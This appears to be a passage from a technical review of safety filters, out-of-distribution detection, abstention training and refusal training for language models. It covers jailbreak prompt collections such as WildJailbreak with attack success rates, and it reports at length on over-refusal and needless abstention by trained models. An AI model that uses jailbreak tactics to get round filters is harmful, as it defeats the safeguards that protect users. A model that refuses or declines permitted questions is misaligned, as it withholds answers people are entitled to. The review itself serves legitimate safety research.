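Suppose two activations each have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.9, so they usually rise and fall together. A prompt at (1, −1) has a first distance of 20 and a second of 2, which gives a score of 18. A prompt at (3, 3) has more extreme values, but its distances are about 9.5 and 18, so its score is about −8.5. The score is high for unusual combinations of activations, but not for values that are merely large.

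Without any harmful examples, the best AUROC was about 85%, from the middle layers of a model with 52 billion parameters. Exposing the detector to ten harmful prompts raised this to 94%. A model 4,000 times smaller, with 13 million parameters, reached 86% when its detector also had ten examples, about the same as the larger model without any.

Bai and colleagues drew the examples from the same collection as the harmful test prompts, so they were far more relevant than the random web pictures used with image classifiers. SAL similarly trains on the kind of outlier it will later have to detect. The result didn't depend heavily on which ten examples were chosen, since five random draws gave standard deviations of one or two points.

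It is unclear whether ten prompts about robbery and insults would help a detector recognise a request about poisons. Testing that would require leaving whole kinds of harm out of the examples. Bai and colleagues note that the version without outliers has an advantage here, because it measures distance from helpfulness prompts and doesn't depend on which harmful examples are available. They don't compare the ten harmful prompts with ten harmless but odd ones, so we don't know how much of the gain comes from the prompts being harmful. The workers also had different instructions for the two collections, and their prompts probably differ in tone and subject too.

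### Modelling only acceptable prompts

In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) build T3, a safety filter based on the idea that developers should model acceptable prompts and flag everything else. They argue that adversarial prompts must depart from natural language to exploit a model's weaknesses. If so, a filter does not need a list of known attacks.

T3 converts each prompt into three vectors, one from each of three existing text-embedding models, which place texts with similar meanings close together. In each case it compares the new prompt with $m$ safe reference prompts and with the other prompts in a test batch of $n$. Every prompt gets a ball that extends to its $k$-th nearest neighbour in its own set, and T3 computes four numbers:

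- Precision is 1 if the new prompt lies inside the ball of any safe prompt, and 0 otherwise.
- Density is the number of safe prompts whose balls contain the new prompt, divided by $km$.
- Recall is the share of safe prompts that lie inside the new prompt's own ball.
- Coverage is 1 if that ball contains at least one safe prompt, and 0 otherwise.

If the batch and the reference prompts come from the same distribution, a given safe prompt is equally likely to have any of the $n$ ranks by distance from the new prompt, so the expected recall is $k/n$. A lower value suggests that the new prompt lies where safe prompts are sparse. T3 then takes the 12 numbers for safe prompts and fits either a Gaussian mixture or a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around a single class. Prompts that fit this model badly get a high OOD score.

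Ganguly and colleagues state that T3's training data contained no harmful examples. Their main description lists three collections of instructions and answers, but an appendix adds a fourth, Bai and colleagues' hh-rlhf, which includes conversations meant to provoke harm. They don't specify which part of hh-rlhf they used, so although T3 needs no prompts labelled harmful, some of the "safe" prompts it was trained on may have been harmful.

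The filter worked very well on hate speech, with an AUROC of 99.4% on the OffensEval benchmark. However, the safe test prompts came from the instruction collections and the harmful ones from other datasets. HatEval, for example, consists of tweets, which a filter could separate from instructions without recognising hatred.

Harmful requests written as instructions are a better test. The table compares T3 with plain Mahalanobis distance computed on one set of embeddings and with PolyGuard, a specialised safety classifier.

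| Harmful prompts | Mahalanobis AUROC (%) | T3, Gaussian mixture AUROC (%) | T3, one-class AUROC (%) | PolyGuard AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 27.2 | 96.8 | 95.8 | 86.7 |
| BeaverTails | 25.2 | 72.8 | 60.8 | 80.7 |
| HarmBench | 41.5 | 75.8 | 81.0 | 86.0 |
| JailbreakBench | 53.6 | 75.9 | 86.2 | 79.0 |
| MaliciousInstruct | 22.4 | 82.8 | 75.9 | 85.0 |
| XSTest | 22.9 | 67.9 | 58.0 | 80.1 |

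On five of the six sets, the Mahalanobis distance did worse than guessing, so by this measure harmful prompts usually looked *more* typical than safe ones. This is probably because a request for bomb-making instructions has the same form as thousands of requests for recipes, while some safe requests are long and peculiar. T3 ranked the prompts much better, but PolyGuard beat both versions on four sets.

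T3's advantage over the simpler distance may also depend on testing many harmful prompts together. T3 had an FPR95 of 21% to 35% on four test sets when it used only precision and density, which compare a prompt with the reference set alone. Adding recall and coverage, which depend on the rest of the batch, reduced this to between 0.1% and 1.6%. If a batch contains many similar attacks, each has close neighbours, so its ball is small and contains no safe prompts. A single attack among ordinary requests has a much larger ball, which probably contains some safe prompts. Coverage could therefore be less informative in a real stream, where attacks are rare.

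The choice of embeddings also matters. With a larger embedding model of four billion parameters, the one-class version had an FPR95 of 41.1% on OffensEval, compared with 2.0% in the main experiment.

### False alarms on harmless requests

Ganguly and colleagues define FPR95 as the share of safe prompts flagged when the filter catches 95% of harmful ones, but they appear to report the share of harmful prompts that T3 misses when it flags 5% of safe ones. In a test with 46 harmful and 250 safe prompts, they report an FPR95 of 4.35%, which is 2 out of 46 but not any whole number out of 250.

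This reading changes the meaning of Ganguly and colleagues' main result on over-refusal. OR-Bench contains safe prompts that language models tend to refuse and toxic prompts that they should refuse. The Gaussian version of T3 had an FPR95 of 22.2%, which under this reading means that it accepted 133 of the 600 toxic prompts as safe. Ganguly and colleagues present such figures as reductions in false alarms, but if this reading is right, the false-alarm rate was fixed at 5% for every method.

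For this test, T3 had also trained on 3,500 safe prompts from OR-Bench, so harmless requests of this kind were no longer unusual relative to its training data. The experiment shows that a developer can reduce false alarms by collecting the right harmless examples, but it didn't measure how often the general version, trained on everyday instructions, would flag a harmless question that sounds alarming.

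A 5% false-alarm rate is high when harmful requests are rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 requests are harmful. A filter that flags 5% of safe requests and misses 22.2% of harmful ones would flag about 78 harmful requests and 4,995 safe ones, so about one in 65 flagged requests would be harmful.

Some of the other tests would give a high score to a filter that flagged anything unfamiliar. T3 had an AUROC above 99% on prompts that violated policies on computer code, but the safe prompts came from the general collections. Testing it on harmless code requests from the same source as the harmful ones would show whether it had detected the violations or just the code. The 46 harmful prompts mentioned above were disguised as study questions, but the test included no harmless study questions for comparison. In WildGuardMix, another benchmark, Ganguly and colleagues counted every prompt labelled "adversarial"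 as harmful, even if a separate label marked it as harmless.

Unfamiliarity is a better criterion when the developer wants to keep a model to one subject. Bai and colleagues suggest it for programming assistants that should avoid other topics. When Ganguly and colleagues used mathematics problems as ID data and subjects such as philosophy and cooking as OOD data, nearly all methods did extremely well, including the simple ones. They also tested pairs of responses from hh-rlhf, counting the preferred response as safe and the rejected one as harmful. Every method scored close to 50% on these pairs, in which the two responses could differ by a single word.

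### Attention pooling and the number of outliers

*AP-OOD* deals with models that have a narrow task, such as summarising BBC news articles. These models can fail on unfamiliar text even when it is harmless. One summariser trained on BBC articles often responded to CNN articles with "All images are copyrighted".

A language model computes a vector for each token (a word or part of a word), and earlier detectors usually averaged these vectors before measuring distance. Averaging can hide the difference between in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) text. Suppose every ID text has token vectors (1, 1) and (−1, −1), while every OOD text has (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both kinds of text average to (0, 0), so a detector that compares only averages can't tell them apart.

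AP-OOD instead learns a vector $w$ that gives more weight to some tokens than others. For tokens $z_1,\dots,z_S$, it computes

$$a_w(Z) = \sum_{s=1}^{S} \frac{e^{\beta w^{\top}z_s}}{\sum_{r=1}^{S}e^{\beta w^{\top}z_r}}\;w^{\top}z_s$$

and compares the result with the same quantity for all the training texts joined together, $\tilde Z$. The squared distance adds up the differences for several learned vectors:

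$$d^2(Z) = \sum_j \big(a_{w_j}(Z)-a_{w_j}(\tilde Z)\big)^2$$

With $\beta = 1$ and $w = (1,1)$, the ID tokens in the example have dot products of 2 and −2 with $w$. The first token gets 98% of the weight, so $a_w$ is about 1.93. Both OOD tokens have a dot product of 0, so $a_w$ is 0 and the squared distance is about 3.7. Setting $\beta$ to 0 gives all tokens equal weight, and with enough vectors the method then reduces to the Mahalanobis distance between averages.

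AP-OOD can train with or without outliers. When it trains with them, it uses the one-class probability that Liznerski and colleagues used for images, $p(\text{ID}\mid Z)=e^{-d^2(Z)}$. As with the image losses, outliers whose distance $d(Z)$ is already large have little effect on training.

The outliers for the news summariser were a random sample from C4, a collection of web text. FPR95 here is the share of out-of-distribution (OOD) texts the detector accepts when it accepts 95% of in-distribution (ID) texts.

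| Method | C4 outliers | CNN and Daily Mail (%) | Newsroom (%) | Reddit posts (%) | Dialogues (%) | Mean (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 0 | 92.16 | 64.02 | 2.43 | 0.17 | 39.69 |
| AP-OOD | 0 | 12.88 | 5.78 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 4.67 |
| AP-OOD | 10,000 | 0.05 | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.11 |

AP-OOD's AUROC improved as the number of outliers increased, but most of the reduction in error came from the new distance, without training on any outliers. The remaining errors were on other news articles, the test texts closest to the ID data, and training on random web text nearly eliminated them. An ordinary binary classifier trained with 10,000 outliers also did well, with a mean FPR95 of 0.97%. It needed only eight outliers to detect Reddit posts and dialogues almost perfectly. Even the version of AP-OOD trained without outliers benefited from some, because the researchers used held-out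 C4 texts to choose its settings.

Outliers were less reliable for an English-to-French translation model. The researchers used 100,000 outliers from ParaCrawl, a collection of translated text, and tested on eight kinds of text, including these four:

| OOD text | FPR95 without outliers (%) | FPR95 with outliers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Koran | 91.07 | 11.63 |
| Subtitles | 66.35 | 29.25 |
| Medical | 61.55 | 79.79 |
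| Law | 89.19 | 95.91 |
| Mean of all eight | 75.25 | 49.40 |

The average improved greatly, but the detector accepted more medical and legal texts than before. *AP-OOD* warns of such a mismatch between auxiliary and test outliers, which using a large number of outliers doesn't remove. The paper also says the method is difficult to extend to large language models, because their training data are so broad, and often secret, that it's unclear what should count as OOD.

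### Making near outliers for text classifiers

Two older methods made outliers that resemble a text classifier's own data instead of drawing them from the web. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2023), in *Pseudo Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection using Pretrained Transformers*, remove the words that reveal a sentence's class. Their method works as follows:

1. Train a classifier and find the words in each training sentence that it pays most attention to.
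2. Replace these words with blanks one at a time, beginning with the most important.
3. Stop when the sentence's Mahalanobis distance from the nearest class exceeds the largest distance found among the training sentences.
4. Retrain the classifier with the altered sentences as an additional class, filling the blanks with random words.

In a banking query such as "transfer fifty dollars to my savings", random words might replace only "transfer" and "savings". The stopping rule is meant to produce sentences just outside the ID data, though one very odd training sentence could move the limit much further out. Random words also tend to make a sentence ungrammatical, so the classifier could learn to detect bad grammar instead of unfamiliar purposes. Character-level cues caused a similar problem in the 2018 text experiments.

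Kim and colleagues report that this training outperformed existing detectors on several benchmarks. They gave some of those detectors an advantage by using the settings that worked best on the test data.

*Contrastive Novelty-Augmented Learning* (CoNAL; Xu, Ren and Jia, 2022) uses a large language model to generate outliers. It prompts the model to name classes that the task doesn't include, then to write examples of each in the task's format. For a classifier of sport and business news, the language model might name health and write several health stories. The classifier then learns to be less confident about the generated examples than about real ones. On average over four datasets, this improved AUROC by 5.5% compared with earlier methods, without reducing accuracy on the original classes. The generated outliers can be fluent and close to the task's format while differing in subject, which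 random words can't ensure, but they cover only the classes that the language model names.

A classifier for sport and business has no correct label for a health story, so the story is unanswerable as well as unfamiliar. But in two of the benchmarks that Kim and colleagues used, the OOD text still has a correct label, positive or negative. In one, the ID data are film reviews labelled by sentiment, and the OOD data are the same kind of reviews after editors reversed their sentiment. In the other, the classifier trains on film reviews and has to reject reviews of businesses. In both, a classifier that assigns the correct label to an OOD review counts as having failed to detect an outlier.

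## Teaching a language model to decline questions it cannot answer

In abstention training, the outliers are questions that the model can't answer correctly. A fox is an outlier for any cat-and-dog classifier, but a question about the capital of Australia may be too hard for one language model and easy for another. A developer therefore has to test the model before choosing the outliers. The training changes the model's own answers, whereas a separate detector screens its input.

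### R-Tuning

*R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) has the model answer each training question once and compares its answers with the correct ones. Each training text then contains the question, the correct answer, a fixed prompt asking whether the model is sure, and either "I am sure" if the model was right or "I am unsure" if it was wrong. The model trains on all these texts with the ordinary language-model loss.

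Suppose two models answer the same four questions, the last of which comes from the paper:

| Question | Correct answer | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of France? | Paris | Paris | Paris |
| What is the capital of Australia? | Canberra | Sydney | Canberra |
| What is the chemical symbol for tungsten? | W | W | Tu |
| Where did Hippolyte Le Bas die? | Paris | Lyon | Rome |

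The developer labels model A "unsure" on the questions about Australia and Le Bas, and model B "unsure" on those about tungsten and Le Bas. If the developer trained model B with model A's labels, model B would learn to express doubt about its correct answer, Canberra, and certainty about its wrong answer on tungsten.

A variant replaces the correct answers in the "unsure" set with phrases such as "It is not known", so the trained model either answers or abstains. Zhang and colleagues tested it on ParaRel, a set of short factual questions, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. They trained on about half the subjects in each set and tested on both halves. The table shows the results for LLaMA-13B, a model with 13 billion parameters. The last column, calculated from the paper's figures, takes the questions the original model answered correctly and gives the share that the trained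 model declined.

| Test questions | Answered (%) | Accuracy on those answered (%) | Original model's accuracy on all (%) | Needless abstention (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, same subjects | 44.0 | 87.1 | 41.5 | 17 |
| ParaRel, new subjects | 30.2 | 76.1 | 34.5 | 40 |
| MMLU, same subjects | 42.5 | 57.5 | 41.4 | 43 |
| MMLU, new subjects | 48.3 | 67.3 | 47.6 | 37 |

On ParaRel, needless abstention more than doubled on new subjects. The MMLU figures are harder to interpret because a model that guesses among four options is right a quarter of the time. Declining a question it could only guess at isn't really a mistake.

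On familiar ParaRel subjects, a model with ordinary fine-tuning, which trains on every correct answer, answered 66.5% of questions correctly and 33.5% incorrectly. The abstaining model answered 38.3% of all questions correctly and 5.7% incorrectly. It is therefore the better choice only if a wrong answer does at least slightly more harm than a right answer does good.

### How unfamiliar examples affect later answers

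In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) changed only the answers attached to unfamiliar questions in the training data. For TriviaQA, they sampled 12 answers to each question from Llama 2 7B before fine-tuning and counted the question as unfamiliar if more than six were wrong. For MMLU, they counted a question as unfamiliar if the model gave the correct answer letter a probability below about 70%.

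Their hypothesis is that a model struggles to learn the individual answers to unfamiliar questions but can still reduce its loss by learning which answers are common among them. The best such "blind guess" is the single distribution over answers

$$P_{\text{unf}} = \underset{P}{\arg\min}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{unfamiliar}} L(P, s_i)$$

where $s_i$ is the training target for question $i$ and $L$ is the loss. In ordinary fine-tuning, $P_{\text{unf}}$ matches how often each answer occurs among the unfamiliar examples.

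In one MMLU experiment, half of the unfamiliar training questions had the answer B and half had C, while the familiar ones used all four letters equally. On the unfamiliar questions, assigning equal probability to all four letters gives an average loss of $\log 4 \approx 1.39$, and splitting the probability equally between B and C gives $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. As test questions became less familiar, the model's predictions approached half B and half C. Another model, trained with all four letters equally common throughout, approached an even spread across the four.

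For TriviaQA, Kang and colleagues compared three sets of training answers:

- **Correct answers throughout:** the model gave more wrong answers as questions became less familiar.
- **"I don't know" for unfamiliar questions:** the model abstained more often as questions became less familiar.
- **The same number of "I don't know" answers, placed at random:** the rate of abstention didn't depend on familiarity.

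Kang and colleagues directly compare selected and random questions, although they present the results as graphs without exact rates. Training on the random set taught the model to abstain but not when to do so. However, "random" means something different here than in Outlier Exposure, where nearly everything in the pool is a real outlier. A random set of questions is heavily contaminated with ones the model can answer. A random draw from the questions the model gets wrong is a closer counterpart to Outlier Exposure.

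### Rewards instead of fixed answers

With reinforcement learning, a developer doesn't need to label questions in advance, because the model receives a reward for each answer it tries. Kang and colleagues gave 2 points for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one. When abstaining also scored −3, the model guessed on unfamiliar questions, since a wrong guess scored no lower than abstaining. When abstaining scored 0, the model increasingly abstained. An answer with probability $p$ of being correct has an expected reward of $2p - 3(1-p)$, which is higher than the 0 points for abstaining only if $p$ is above 0.6.

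Such a reward doesn't guarantee that a model will abstain on the right questions. In *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), a small model trained on school mathematics problems received 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and $-\lambda$ for a wrong answer. Its initial accuracy was 70.1%, so answering and abstaining had equal expected rewards at

$$\lambda^* = \frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{0.701}{0.299} \approx 2.34$$

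With a penalty 25% above this, the model still answered 94% of problems, because training soon raised its accuracy above the 75% needed to make answering worthwhile. With four times the penalty, it needed 90% accuracy but reached only 77% to 80%, and it stopped answering within 80 training steps. Raising the penalty therefore took the model from answering almost everything to answering nothing, instead of making it decline only the harder problems.

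Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, also found no consistent gain from four versions of reinforcement learning on Qwen3-14B. The reinforcement learning used only 504 training questions, so a larger run might do better.

For longer texts, the same problem can affect the reward model, which estimates whether claims are true. If its training data contain true claims that are unfamiliar to it, it learns to give unfamiliar claims high rewards. Kang and colleagues therefore trained the reward model on text generated by its own base model, in which unfamiliar claims are mostly false. Using this reward model instead of one trained on GPT-3.5's text raised the share of true claims from 53% to 64% in biographies and from 54% to 80% in plot summaries.

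### Always wrong, inconsistent or randomly chosen questions

A single answer can be a lucky guess, so later methods sample several. R-Tuning-U, a second variant of R-Tuning, ignores correctness. It samples ten answers to each question, calculates their entropy (a measure of how varied they are) and labels the half of the questions with the most varied answers "unsure". *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) presents CRaFT, which uses both correctness and consistency. It attaches "I don't know" to questions that the model usually gets wrong, starting with those whose answers vary most. A stricter rule, R-Tuning-01, keeps only questions whose ten answers are all right or all wrong.

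The table shows how each rule would probably treat a question about the capital of Australia.

| Ten sampled answers | R-Tuning-U | CRaFT | R-Tuning-01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra every time | Sure | Answer | Answer |
| Canberra three times, seven different wrong answers | Unsure | "I don't know" | Left out |
| Sydney every time | Sure | Left out | "I don't know" |
| Ten different wrong answers | Unsure | "I don't know" | "I don't know" |

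The rules differ most on the confident mistake, "Sydney every time", which resembles the fox that a classifier confidently labels a dog.

Zhang and colleagues compared R-Tuning-U with their original rule by average precision, which is higher when a model's confidence ranks its correct answers above its wrong ones. R-Tuning-U did better in all six comparisons on ParaRel but only two of six on MMLU. R-Tuning-U labels exactly half the questions "unsure", while the original rule labels as many as the model gets wrong, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of which questions were chosen.

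CRaFT also accounts for "I don't know" labels that can become outdated when fine-tuning enables a model to answer a question it previously got wrong. Zhu, Ma and colleagues first fine-tuned the model briefly on questions it already answered well. Its accuracy rose on 69% of the MMLU questions it had originally got right less than half the time, but on only 12% to 23% of such questions in TriviaQA. CRaFT leaves the questions on which the model improved out of the "I don't know" set.

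The next table gives results for Llama 3 8B after training on 10,000 TriviaQA questions, four fifths of them labelled "I don't know". Natural Questions (NQ), which wasn't used in training, consists of questions people typed into a search engine. The percentages are calculated from the paper's shares of correct and wrong answers.

| Questions labelled "I don't know" | TriviaQA answered (%) | Accuracy on those (%) | NQ answered (%) | Accuracy on those (%) |
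|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 100 | 66.8 | 100 | 40.3 |
| Answered wrongly | 58.6 | 77.5 | 42.8 | 40.2 |
| Answered wrongly and least consistently | 67.1 | 73.2 | 63.9 | 34.9 |
| CRaFT | 54.4 | 80.0 | 46.5 | 40.9 |

Selecting inconsistent questions made the model answer more often but less accurately. On TriviaQA, the full CRaFT method made it answer less often but more accurately. CRaFT gave fewer correct answers than the simple rule in seven of eight comparisons across two models and four test sets, although the paper presents it as a remedy for needless abstention. Its advantage was mainly that it gave fewer wrong answers.

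An, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Purging the Gray Zone*, come closest to testing boundary-near selection for abstention. Their method, GeoDe, fits a linear classifier, or probe, to predict from a model's activations $x$ whether it will answer a question correctly. The signed distance from the probe's boundary is

$$d(x) = \frac{w^{\top}x+b}{\lVert w\rVert_2}$$

where $w$ and $b$ are the probe's weights and offset. Positive values predict a correct answer and negative ones a wrong answer. GeoDe keeps the 25% of questions farthest from the boundary on either side, and attaches "I don't know" to those with a negative distance.

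An and colleagues measure reliability by the harmonic mean of two scores, one for answering questions the original model got right and one for declining those it got wrong. A model that does well on only one of these gets a low result. For Qwen3-8B trained on TriviaQA, the scores were:

| Training questions | TriviaQA | NQ |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random, labelled by one answer | 75.0 | 58.7 |
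| Ten right or ten wrong answers | 76.2 | 60.0 |
| Farthest from the boundary | 77.6 | 61.6 |
| Midway | 74.6 | 58.4 |
| Nearest the boundary | 73.2 | 58.0 |

Training on questions near the probe's boundary worked worse than training on a random set, the opposite of what we would expect if selecting data near the boundary helped. But the probe also supplied the labels, and near its boundary it was barely better than guessing. Many of the nearest questions must have been mislabeled, so the result doesn't show that ambiguous questions with accurate labels would be harmful. In a second version, which applied the probe after the model's answer, training on the questions farthest from the boundary gave a score of 75.6 on TriviaQA, slightly below the ten-sample rule.

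Neither An and colleagues nor CRaFT compares questions the model always fails, questions it answers inconsistently and random questions under the same conditions. An and colleagues have no training set of only inconsistently answered questions, and CRaFT has none of only always-failed questions.

A different approach is to choose typical failures. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *GRAIT*, calculate the gradient of the "I don't know" loss for each unknown question and select those that agree most with the average, $\bar g_{\text{unknown}}$. To limit needless abstention, they give a selected question with gradient $g$ more weight when

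$$\langle g,\; \bar g_{\text{unknown}}-\bar g_{\text{known}}\rangle$$

is large. Here $\bar g_{\text{known}}$ is the average gradient that the known questions would have with the same "I don't know" label. Suppose the averages are (2, 1) for unknown questions and (1, 2) for known ones. A question with gradient (3, 1) scores 7 on agreement and 2 on this difference, while one with (2, −1) scores 3 and 3. The first does more to teach abstention, but it also pushes the model harder towards abstaining on known questions, so it gets less weight.

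Near examples can help when their labels are clear. *Regime Boundary Alignment for Evidence-Gated Question Answering* (2026) studies models that should answer only if a supplied document contains the answer. When the abstention examples in training used random wrong documents instead of ones matched to the question, the model still answered in 66.6% of cases where it should have abstained. It had apparently learned to abstain when the document was on another subject, but not to check whether the document contained the answer.

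All these rules also depend on how the developer asks the questions. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) reports that when the prompt offers the option to abstain, models abstain on questions they can answer. A developer who includes that option in the initial test could mistake questions the model can answer for ones it can't.

### Needless abstention and the share of "I don't know" answers

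The number of abstention examples matters as well as their selection. An and colleagues kept the training set at 20,000 questions and found that labelling a larger share with real answers, rather than "I don't know", increased both correct and wrong answers. A selection rule can therefore seem to make a model more cautious simply because it labels more questions "I don't know".

GeoDe itself reduced the number of correct answers in a test where the model received a passage containing the answer. The original model got 71.2% right and 28.8% wrong. After GeoDe training with the probe applied to the question, it got 51.5% right and 9.2% wrong, compared with 61.0% and 11.8% for R-Tuning. Accuracy on answered questions was almost the same for both methods, at about 85% and 84%, so GeoDe made fewer errors than R-Tuning mostly because it answered fewer questions.

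*DeclineCraft* (2026), a benchmark that combines retrieved documents with a model's own knowledge, shows a similar drawback in models trained with another method, Trust-Align. Training raised the smaller model's rate of correct abstention from 35.7% to 89.3%, but the trained model attempted only 43.6% of answerable questions. The original model correctly answered 43.2% of the 395 answerable questions that the trained model declined, which suggests that about 170 of those abstentions were needless. The benchmark tests these models outside the tasks they were trained for, where needless abstentions may be more common.

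### Transfer to new subjects

Zhang and colleagues call abstention a "meta-skill" that carries over between tasks. Their strongest evidence is that a 13-billion-parameter model trained with R-Tuning declined 96% to 98% of the questions in three sets that have no correct answer, such as why mice can catch cats, compared with 2% to 12% for the same model after ordinary fine-tuning. These sets contain no similar questions with real answers, so a model that declined any odd-sounding question would also do well.

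The evidence on ordinary questions is mixed, as the ParaRel results showed. When Zhu, Ma and colleagues trained Llama 3 on TriviaQA and tested it on NQ, the simple correctness rule led it to decline 57% of questions without improving its accuracy on those it answered. Llama 2 7B's accuracy on the NQ questions it answered did rise, from 29.3% to 37.0% with the simple rule and to 41.4% with CRaFT.

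An and colleagues tested two models, and on both, GeoDe had higher reliability scores than R-Tuning on all three unfamiliar test sets. On NQ, however, R-Tuning did no better than a prompt telling the untrained model to abstain when uncertain. Both methods scored 58.7 on Llama 3, while on Qwen3 R-Tuning scored 58.7 and the prompt scored 59.8. Terven and colleagues trained a separate answer selector on TriviaQA, which improved results there but scored worse on NQ than declining every question. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) likewise cites earlier findings that abstention training generalises poorly across domains.

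## Refusal training with harmless near-misses

The harmless requests in refusal training can be general, such as asking for a recipe, or near-misses, which resemble harmful requests in wording or subject. For example, "How do I kill a Python process?" is a near-miss for "How do I kill my neighbour?"

### How refusal training causes over-refusal

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on harmful requests paired with refusals, and one of the requests is "How do I kill my neighbour?" This request expresses an intention to harm someone, but it also contains the word "kill" and the ordinary phrase "How do I". The model can lower its training loss by refusing every request that contains "kill". If no harmless request in the data contains that word, training won't penalise this shortcut, and the model will also refuse to answer "How do I kill a Python process?"

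Developers therefore usually add harmless requests with helpful answers. With harmful requests $x_h$, refusals $y_r$, harmless requests $x_b$ and answers $y_a$, the training loss is

$$L = \alpha\sum_i \ell(x_h^i, y_r^i) + (1-\alpha)\sum_j \ell(x_b^j, y_a^j)$$

where $\ell$ is the ordinary language-model loss and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the harmful requests. Suppose the model refuses requests containing "kill" with a probability of 95% and other requests with a probability of 1%. Counting only the choice between answering and refusing, the Python question has a loss of $-\log 0.05 \approx 3.00$, and a request for a cake recipe has a loss of $-\log 0.99 \approx 0.01$. The recipe does almost nothing to correct the shortcut, just as easy outliers do little to improve a detector.

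In refusal training, the developer starts with requests the model should reject and selects near-misses it should accept, which reverses the usual set-up for an image detector, where the starting data should be accepted and the selected outliers rejected. Contamination therefore has the opposite effect. A harmful request among the near-misses teaches a language model to help with it, whereas an ordinary dog among the outliers teaches an image detector to reject dogs.

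Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, measured how training on harmful requests alone affects a model's refusal of harmless prompts. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 1,194 harmful requests from WildJailbreak, a collection of prompts that use role-play and similar tactics to get around a model's refusals. WildJailbreak also contains harmless prompts written in the same style. The model's refusal rate rose from 22.4% to 83.8% on these prompts and from 4.5% to 32.0% on plain harmless prompts. Training on the same number of plain harmless prompts instead gave rates of 32.4% and 4.7%, so most of the increase came from the harmful data rather than from fine-tuning itself.

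Gupta and colleagues then alternated the harmful requests with an equal number of harmless prompts in the jailbreak style. This reduced the two refusal rates to 49.0% and 14.3%. WildJailbreak attacks succeeded 11.5% of the time before training, 2.1% after training on harmful requests alone, and 5.1% after training on the mixture.

### Extracting triggers from harmful requests

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, make near-misses from the harmful training data. They define a refusal trigger as the wording that remains in a harmful request after removing the parts that directly signal harmful intent. In one of their examples, the harmful request is about how to break into a locked filing cabinet in an office and steal sensitive documents, and the trigger is about how to access the cabinet and retrieve the documents "legally and securely".

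They extract triggers as follows:

1. Give GPT-4o a harmful request and ask it to list the harmless events in it, such as opening a cabinet.
2. Ask for a harmless version of the request that keeps those events and changes as little else as possible.
3. Submit the new version to GPT-4o, and start again with a different random seed if it refuses.

The last step guards against contamination, but it also discards any harmless request that GPT-4o over-refuses. Those may be among the most useful near-misses.

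To test whether resemblance causes refusals, Xue and colleagues rewrote each trigger at three levels of decreasing similarity. Level 1 is a paraphrase, level 2 may drop one element, and level 3 may drop any number. The level 3 version of the cabinet request is only a question about how to obtain documents safely from an office. They fine-tuned a Llama 3 model from which other developers had removed most refusals. With $\alpha = 0.2$, it refused 71.4% of the triggers, 64.3% of the level 2 versions and 45.4% of the level 3 versions. Before this fine-tuning, it had refused less than 4% of each.

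Xue and colleagues also compared activations in another model and found that the harmless prompts it refused were closer to the triggers than the ones it answered. This is only a correlation, but it agrees with their rewriting experiment, in which they controlled the similarity directly.

### 248 triggers compared with 22,000 general instructions

Xue and colleagues used 248 triggers with helpful answers as the harmless half of the training data and compared these with about 22,000 examples from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers. The table shows the results for the Llama 3 model after ordinary fine-tuning, where lower scores are better.

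| Test prompts | Before training (%) | With Alpaca (%) | With triggers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Harmless, refused:* | | | |
| Koala (general conversation) | 5.0 | 57.2 | 21.1 |
| JailbreakBench, harmless half | 10.0 | 96.0 | 56.0 |
| School mathematics | 0.0 | 95.8 | 1.0 |
| Database questions | 0.8 | 99.1 | 5.4 |
| OR-Bench, hard subset | 16.8 | 99.9 | 59.2 |
| *Harmful, answered:* | | | |
| SORRY-Bench | 85.7 | 1.4 | 8.0 |
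| JailbreakBench, harmful half | 80.0 | 0.0 | 3.0 |
| HEx-PHI | 84.6 | 0.0 | 2.1 |

A set of examples nearly 90 times smaller than the Alpaca set produced far fewer needless refusals. However, the Alpaca baseline is suspiciously weak. A model trained on 22,000 ordinary instructions should not refuse 96% of mathematics problems, which look nothing like harmful requests. The refusals evidently dominated training, and a lower $\alpha$ might have given Alpaca a much better result.

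The comparison was more believable with reinforcement learning, in which Xue and colleagues rewarded the same Llama 3 model according to fixed rules that check its responses. With Alpaca, the model no longer refused nearly everything. It refused no mathematics problems and only 6.7% of the Koala prompts, but still refused 67% of the harmless JailbreakBench prompts and 98.5% of the OR-Bench ones. Triggers lowered these last two rates to 18% and 57.1%, which suggests that near-misses do help with prompts that sound harmful.

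Models trained with triggers were less safe than those trained with Alpaca. Xue and colleagues tested four combinations of model and training method on three sets of harmful requests, and the model trained with triggers answered more of them in all 12 comparisons. The largest difference came with reinforcement learning, where the model answered 8.2% of SORRY-Bench requests when trained with Alpaca and 25.3% when trained with triggers.

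The models also became less useful than they were before training. Xue and colleagues write that their method brings refusals of harmless prompts below the starting level, but in their results for ordinary fine-tuning, the refusal rate rose in nine of ten comparisons and stayed at zero in the tenth. One Qwen2.5 model refused 75% of the harmless JailbreakBench prompts, up from 6%. In all four settings, the models trained with triggers refused over half of the OR-Bench prompts.

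Refusals were counted by searching for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot". A response that politely changes the subject would therefore count as an answer, which could make a model look more useful and less safe than it is.

### Boundary pairs for a policy within one topic

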